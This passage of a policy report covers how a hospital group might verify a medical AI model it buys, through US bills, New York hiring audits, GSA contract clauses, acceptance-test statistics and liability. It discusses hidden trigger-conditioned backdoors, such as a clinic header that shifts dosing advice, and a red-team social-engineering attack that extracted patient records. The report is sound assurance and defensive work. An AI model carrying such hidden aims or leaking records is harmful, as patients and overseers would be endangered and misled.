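Three major bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

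The SAFE AI Act would stop vendors from choosing their own examiners, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it now, those measures would not start until mid-2028.

None of the bills appears to be aimed at the hospital's vendor. When legislators introduced the original version of the FRONTIER Act in July, a sponsor said it focused only on a handful of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier federal draft did not directly cover most companies that deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

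These laws could still help a buyer whose vendor fine-tunes a frontier developer's model, because that developer would have undergone an audit. But the buyer would need separate evidence about the fine-tuned version.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, so it shows what can happen after such a law takes effect. On paper, the law looks better than most of the instruments in the table. It covers tools regardless of how they were built, requires an independent auditor to measure what each tool does, and bars employers from using a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

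The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. An employer using a tool for the first time can also rely on an audit based on other employers' data, which may be a poor guide to the results for its own candidates.

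For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't use a covered tool.

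Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found that vague definitions of hiring tools and independent auditors had weakened the law, and that auditors had trouble getting data. The law places its main duty on employers, but the vendor often holds the information an auditor needs. The hospital group could face the same problem.

The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies, they found at least 17 potential cases. They also tested how the city's helpline handled complaints, and three quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

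A law that relies on complaints works best for harms that people can see. A rejected candidate rarely knows how a tool scored anyone else, and a patient who gets a bad reply cannot know how the model answers others. A law requiring audits of medical models would probably need a public list of the products it covers and inspectors who check them without waiting for complaints. New York's experience comes from one weakly enforced law, and stronger designs, such as Gujarat's, could do better.

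### Hidden aims and other untested claims

No current standard or law includes a test of the claim that a model has no hidden or conditional aims. Adversarial prompts are mostly attempts to break through safeguards, and might reveal a conditional fault only by luck. In the hospital example, the trigger is a clinic's ordinary header, which an attacker would have no reason to try.

A standard for finding such triggers would be hard to write. Auditors need a procedure that gives similar results whoever carries it out, but the best searches depend on the data behind each model and the searcher's skill. Even Egler's agent, with all its tools, often missed malicious models. Certifying from such searches that a model has no hidden aims would be misleading.

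A more modest standard could require vendors to show auditors their fine-tuning data. Auditors would have to search it for repeated headers and other unusual patterns, test the most suspicious ones, and publish how many they tested. The hospital group would then know how thorough the search was. The AI Controls Matrix would be a natural place to add this requirement, because auditors who use it already examine training and testing records.

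Of the other kinds of claim, resistance to misuse gets the most coverage, because security certifiers have decades of experience with attackers and AIUC-1 tests agents with hostile prompts. Auditors who follow the matrix can check a vendor's training records, but that would not be enough to establish that the vendor used only the 40,000 examples it named. A failure rate in ordinary use depends on who the users are, so a general standard can require a vendor to measure it but cannot supply the test messages. For the claim about chest pain, the messages have to come from patients like the hospital group's own.

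## Contract terms, acceptance tests and liability

The hospital group can use its contract to set how often a model may fail its own patients, which no general standard can do. It can write the chest-pain claim into the agreement, test the model before paying, and settle in advance what happens if the claim proves false. The group has the most leverage before it signs. The US government, which has far more leverage than any hospital, has recently written its own contract terms, which private buyers can borrow.

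### What American agencies ask of vendors

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) lists what US federal agencies must or may request when they buy language models. It concerns truthfulness and political neutrality rather than safety, but buyers could make similar requests to check other claims. Agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for test results and methods, system prompts, and details of any fine-tuning or filters that the vendor has added to another company's model.

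The hospital group needs that last item most, but it is optional. A vendor could satisfy the compulsory list with documents about the base model alone. OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable. OMB's most useful instruction is to label the relevant requirements as material to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

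The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has gone further with a standard contract clause. It released drafts in March and June 2026, then issued the final text as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and it overrides conflicting terms of service.

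Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government may run automated tests for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. Zava (2026) adds in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the government can test the system as deployed and configured for its users. A vendor therefore cannot insist that the government test only a stripped-down version, which is how Windows NT was tested.

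GSA had more trouble with its broader demands. The June draft required contractors to "ensure" that models followed the "unbiased AI principles", while the final clause mostly drops that term and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. A hospital that asked a vendor to "ensure alignment" would probably have the same trouble.

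### The terms one by one

In a warranty, the vendor promises that a named configuration fails on fewer than 0.1% of chest-pain messages. Without this, the vendor could say after an accident that "safe" meant something else. The British government's standard terms for cloud services, from its purchasing agency CCS (2025), make suppliers warrant that all statements they made while competing for the contract "were and remain true and accurate". This turns sales claims into contractual promises, but it helps the buyer only if the claims were specific.

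The contract should require the vendor to identify the base model, give the laboratory access to the fine-tuning data, and hand over every safety test result, including those for discarded versions. This stops the vendor from relying on the base developer's scores or showing only the best of 27 attempts. The vendor should also warrant that these results are complete, so that hiding a bad one is itself a breach.

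GSA's clause gives contractors seven days to report a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less truthful. Zava points out that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the altered model may already be in use, and a vendor that never tests may never identify a change at all. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a term in the June draft that suits the hospital better, requiring at least 30 days' notice before any planned material change. That term would need an exception for urgent corrections to dangerous advice.

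**A right to retest.** Notice of a model change is of little use if the old model disappears before the buyer can test its replacement. The GSA clause requires a contractor to use reasonable efforts to offer both models together for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. A contractor that depends on another company's model may be unable to do this. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The hospital's vendor runs a downloaded base model, so it can promise the overlap without qualification.

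**Logs and incident reports.** If a reply harms a patient, somebody has to establish which adapter, instructions and documents produced it. GSA requires contractors to provide a summary of the steps, sources and routing decisions that their systems record, but warns in the clause that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". Contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. That is too slow for a model giving dangerous medical advice, so the hospital group might ask for 24 hours. According to the law firm JWS (2025), Australia's model clauses for AI tools built for its government also require a way to stop the system immediately.

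The contract should let the group suspend the model without penalty, have faults fixed at the vendor's expense, and leave with a refund if the fixes fail. Otherwise the group may keep using a bad model because leaving costs too much. When GSA ends a contract for cause, it can recover some of the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the order's value.

The GSA clause also requires contractors to delete government data and fine-tuned weights when a contract closes, unless the government directs otherwise. If a hospital copied this term without an exception and a patient sued two years later, nobody could test the adapter used to produce the disputed advice. The laboratory should keep a sealed copy of the adapter until the time limit for claims has passed.

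European buyers can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document with no official force, or from a lighter version for other systems. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the clauses as an emerging reference for private contracts too. They largely follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so a buyer would probably still have to set its own acceptable failure rate. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, the law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells objected that the 2023 light version leaves public buyers to decide which clauses to use and which standards to cite. A hospital without the expertise to make those choices would be safer starting from the high-risk version and deleting what it does not need.

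### The acceptance test

An acceptance test is one that the buyer runs, or commissions, before agreeing that a product meets the contract. For the chest-pain claim, it would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor loads the version it intends to deliver, with the group's message templates and records connection, and the laboratory records the configuration.
2. The group picks messages from its own records that the vendor has never held.
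3. The group writes down what counts as a failure, how many failures it will allow, and how many attempts the vendor gets.
4. The laboratory sends the messages to the live service and a sample of them to the base model.
5. Two clinicians score each reply without knowing what produced it, and a third settles disagreements. Mixing in nurses' old replies shows how the model compares with current care.
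6. The group compares the number of failures with the pass mark.

A search for "chest pain" would miss a patient who complained of indigestion and had a heart attack the next day. The group should therefore also start with patients who had confirmed heart attacks and look for what they wrote beforehand. These cases would be more common in the selection than among ordinary messages, so the laboratory should report them separately.

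The messages pass through the vendor's servers during the test. The contract can forbid the vendor from keeping them or training on them, but the group should still use new messages for any later pass-or-fail test. The group gets only about 1,000 new chest-pain messages a month.

The pass mark has to protect the vendor as well as the patients. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 messages without a failure would support the claim. But a very good model that fails once in 10,000 messages has a 26% chance of at least one failure in such a test, so the group would often reject the product it wants. A larger test can allow a few failures. For a model with failure rate *p*, the chance of passing a test of *n* messages with up to two failures is approximately

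P(pass) = e^(−*np*) · (1 + *np* + (*np*)²/2)

| Failures allowed | Messages needed | Chance that a model failing 0.1% of the time passes | Chance that a model failing 0.01% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| One | 4,750 | 5% | 92% |
| Two | 6,300 | 5% | 97% |

Before it sees any results, the group must choose how many messages to send and how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans to send 3,000 messages and allow no failures, but sees one and agrees to send another 1,750 and allow one failure in total. A model that fails on 0.1% of messages would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Letting the vendor correct its model and try again also raises the chance of accepting such a model. If the vendor may try again once, the group needs about 7,200 messages per attempt, with two failures allowed in each, to keep the overall chance at 5%.

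If two clinicians each score all 7,200 replies at a minute per reply, they would need 240 hours in total, which costs $36,000 at $150 an hour. A smaller sample is enough for the base model, because comparing it with the fine-tuned model is most informative for more common faults, such as advice to change a dose.

### From tender to decision

Suppose the hospital group invites bids. Its tender describes the patients, the templates and the records connection, states the four claims it wants supported, and includes the contract terms so that vendors can price them. Three vendors reply. The group rejects one because it will allow tests only on a demonstration copy, and another because it offers the base developer's safety scores and will not say what data it used for fine-tuning.

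The third vendor names its base model, deposits its 40,000 training examples with the laboratory, and discloses that it trained four versions, one of which told patients to skip doses. This disclosure counts in its favour because it suggests the vendor looks for faults and reports them. The laboratory adds a test for whether the model tells patients to skip doses.

In the first acceptance test, the model fails on nine of 7,200 chest-pain messages. In seven of the nine, the patient blamed the pain on indigestion. The vendor trains a new adapter with added examples of this kind and uses its second attempt at the test. The model fails on one of 7,200 new messages, so it passes.

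The laboratory finds a repeated clinic header in the training data and adds it to the cues it tests. No cue shifts the dosing advice by more than the agreed limit. But on the third day of attacks, a specialist posing as a patient's daughter gets the model to reveal the patient's next appointment, which refutes the claim about records.

The group therefore buys the model but switches off the records connection until the vendor fixes the leak and the specialists repeat their attacks. Because this changes the configuration, the laboratory first reruns its stored tests with the connection off.

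| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The evidence supports all four claims and the vendor accepts the terms | Buy |
| The model passes on chest pain but reveals a record | Buy without the records connection |
| The model passes the tests but the vendor withholds its training data | Buy only for drafts that nurses approve |
| The model fails both attempts on chest pain | Refuse it for any message that may mention symptoms |
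| The vendor hides a bad result or blocks tests of the live service | Refuse |

Having nurses approve drafts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a nurse who has approved 500 good drafts may stop reading closely. The group could occasionally insert drafts with known errors and count how many the nurses catch.

### Who pays when the claim is false

A warranty on the failure rate offers little protection when a single patient is injured. With 12,000 chest-pain messages a year, a model that fails 0.1% of the time would give 12 dangerous replies a year on average without breaching the warranty. Because the count varies by chance, the group would need to find 19 to have good statistical evidence that the true rate was above the limit. The contract therefore needs a separate indemnity, in which the vendor agrees to cover the group's losses from any reply that fails to send a patient with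 chest pain to emergency care, whatever the overall rate.

An indemnity is worth only what the vendor can pay. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If a hospital's vendor charges $400,000 a year and a missed heart attack costs $2 million, the hospital would bear $1.6 million of the loss under such a cap. Removing the cap would not help much if the vendor has 15 employees and few assets.

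Insurance can fill the gap, and insurers may also organise testing themselves. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how American insurers, alarmed at fires from electric light bulbs, set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894, which became Underwriters' Laboratories. Insurers pay for many of the fires that bad products cause, so their interests partly match the public's. But such laboratories earn much of their income from testing fees, and Anderson finds American ones reluctant to withdraw approvals as attacks improve, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

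AIUC already combines certification with insurance for AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and require frontier companies that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers those risks. The hospital group should ask its vendor for the same cover and read the policy itself to check whether it covers wrong medical advice, whether a new adapter voids it, and whether other customers' claims could exhaust it.

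A certificate can also shift losses onto people who never saw it. The Common Criteria leave the legal framework to the authorities that apply them and do not specify who pays when a certified product fails. Anderson argues that such schemes were meant to make risks more transparent but became a liability shield, particularly in the public sector and banking. An organisation could answer complaints by saying it had bought an evaluated product.

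The hospital's managers could misuse an acceptance test in the same way. Anderson observes that when a confusing infusion pump leads to a fatal dose, people tend to blame the nurse rather than the director who bought pumps with different controls. The group may likewise be tempted to blame a nurse who approves a dangerous draft. It could guard against this by accepting responsibility to patients for the model's replies, whatever the test result, and recovering what it can from the vendor.

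Regulators can act against false claims even when the contract is weak. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, and that the company had trained or fine-tuned the model only to classify academic writing. The FTC had earlier taken action against IntelliVision, which had claimed without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

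In a case closer to the hospital's, the Texas attorney general settled in 2024 with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Such cases can deter exaggeration, but they usually come after customers have relied on the claim, and an order to stop making it does not compensate an injured patient.

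The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. That could help patients directly, but the draft is aimed at frontier AI and may not cover the hospital's vendor.

Ordinary negligence law may matter sooner. Anderson notes that US rules don't generally require independent testing of cars, but most American carmakers have their domestic models tested independently because American courts judge them by the norm that European testing set. If acceptance tests became normal for medical AI models, a vendor or hospital that skipped them would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

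### Buyers with little bargaining power

Few buyers could get all these terms. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to GSA's June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA then softened several requirements. If a rural clinic asked a large vendor for an uncapped indemnity, the vendor would probably offer only its standard terms.

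The clinic can still control how much it depends on the vendor. It can pay monthly instead of signing for three years, keep its old way of answering messages, and use the model only for tasks where a mistake does little harm. It can also run its own tests through an ordinary account if the terms of service allow. If it can negotiate only one term, it should probably ask for the right to leave without penalty when the model changes or fails a test, because that right makes its own tests worth running.

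A buyer has more options when it joins with other buyers. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that GSA negotiated a 40% discount on Claude usage for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase. Small agencies therefore get a price they would have struggled to negotiate alone. A group of hospitals could negotiate together in the same way for notice, retests and access to training data.

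Pooling also lets buyers gather a large enough sample sooner. A clinic that receives 100 chest-pain messages a month would need six years to collect 7,200, while ten such clinics could do it in just over seven months. They would not need to exchange patients' messages, because each could send its own to the vendor's service and share only the scores. Clinicians from different clinics would first have to score some of the same invented messages to check that they apply the same definition of failure.

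A pooled result describes only the average clinic. If one clinic supplies a tenth of the messages and the model fails on 0.5% of those but almost none of the others, the overall failure rate is only about 0.05%. Each clinic should also check its own results, especially if its patients differ in language or age. A clinic with 720 messages and no failures could rule out a failure rate above about 0.4%, which is a weaker claim than the pooled one but much better evidence than the vendor's marketing.
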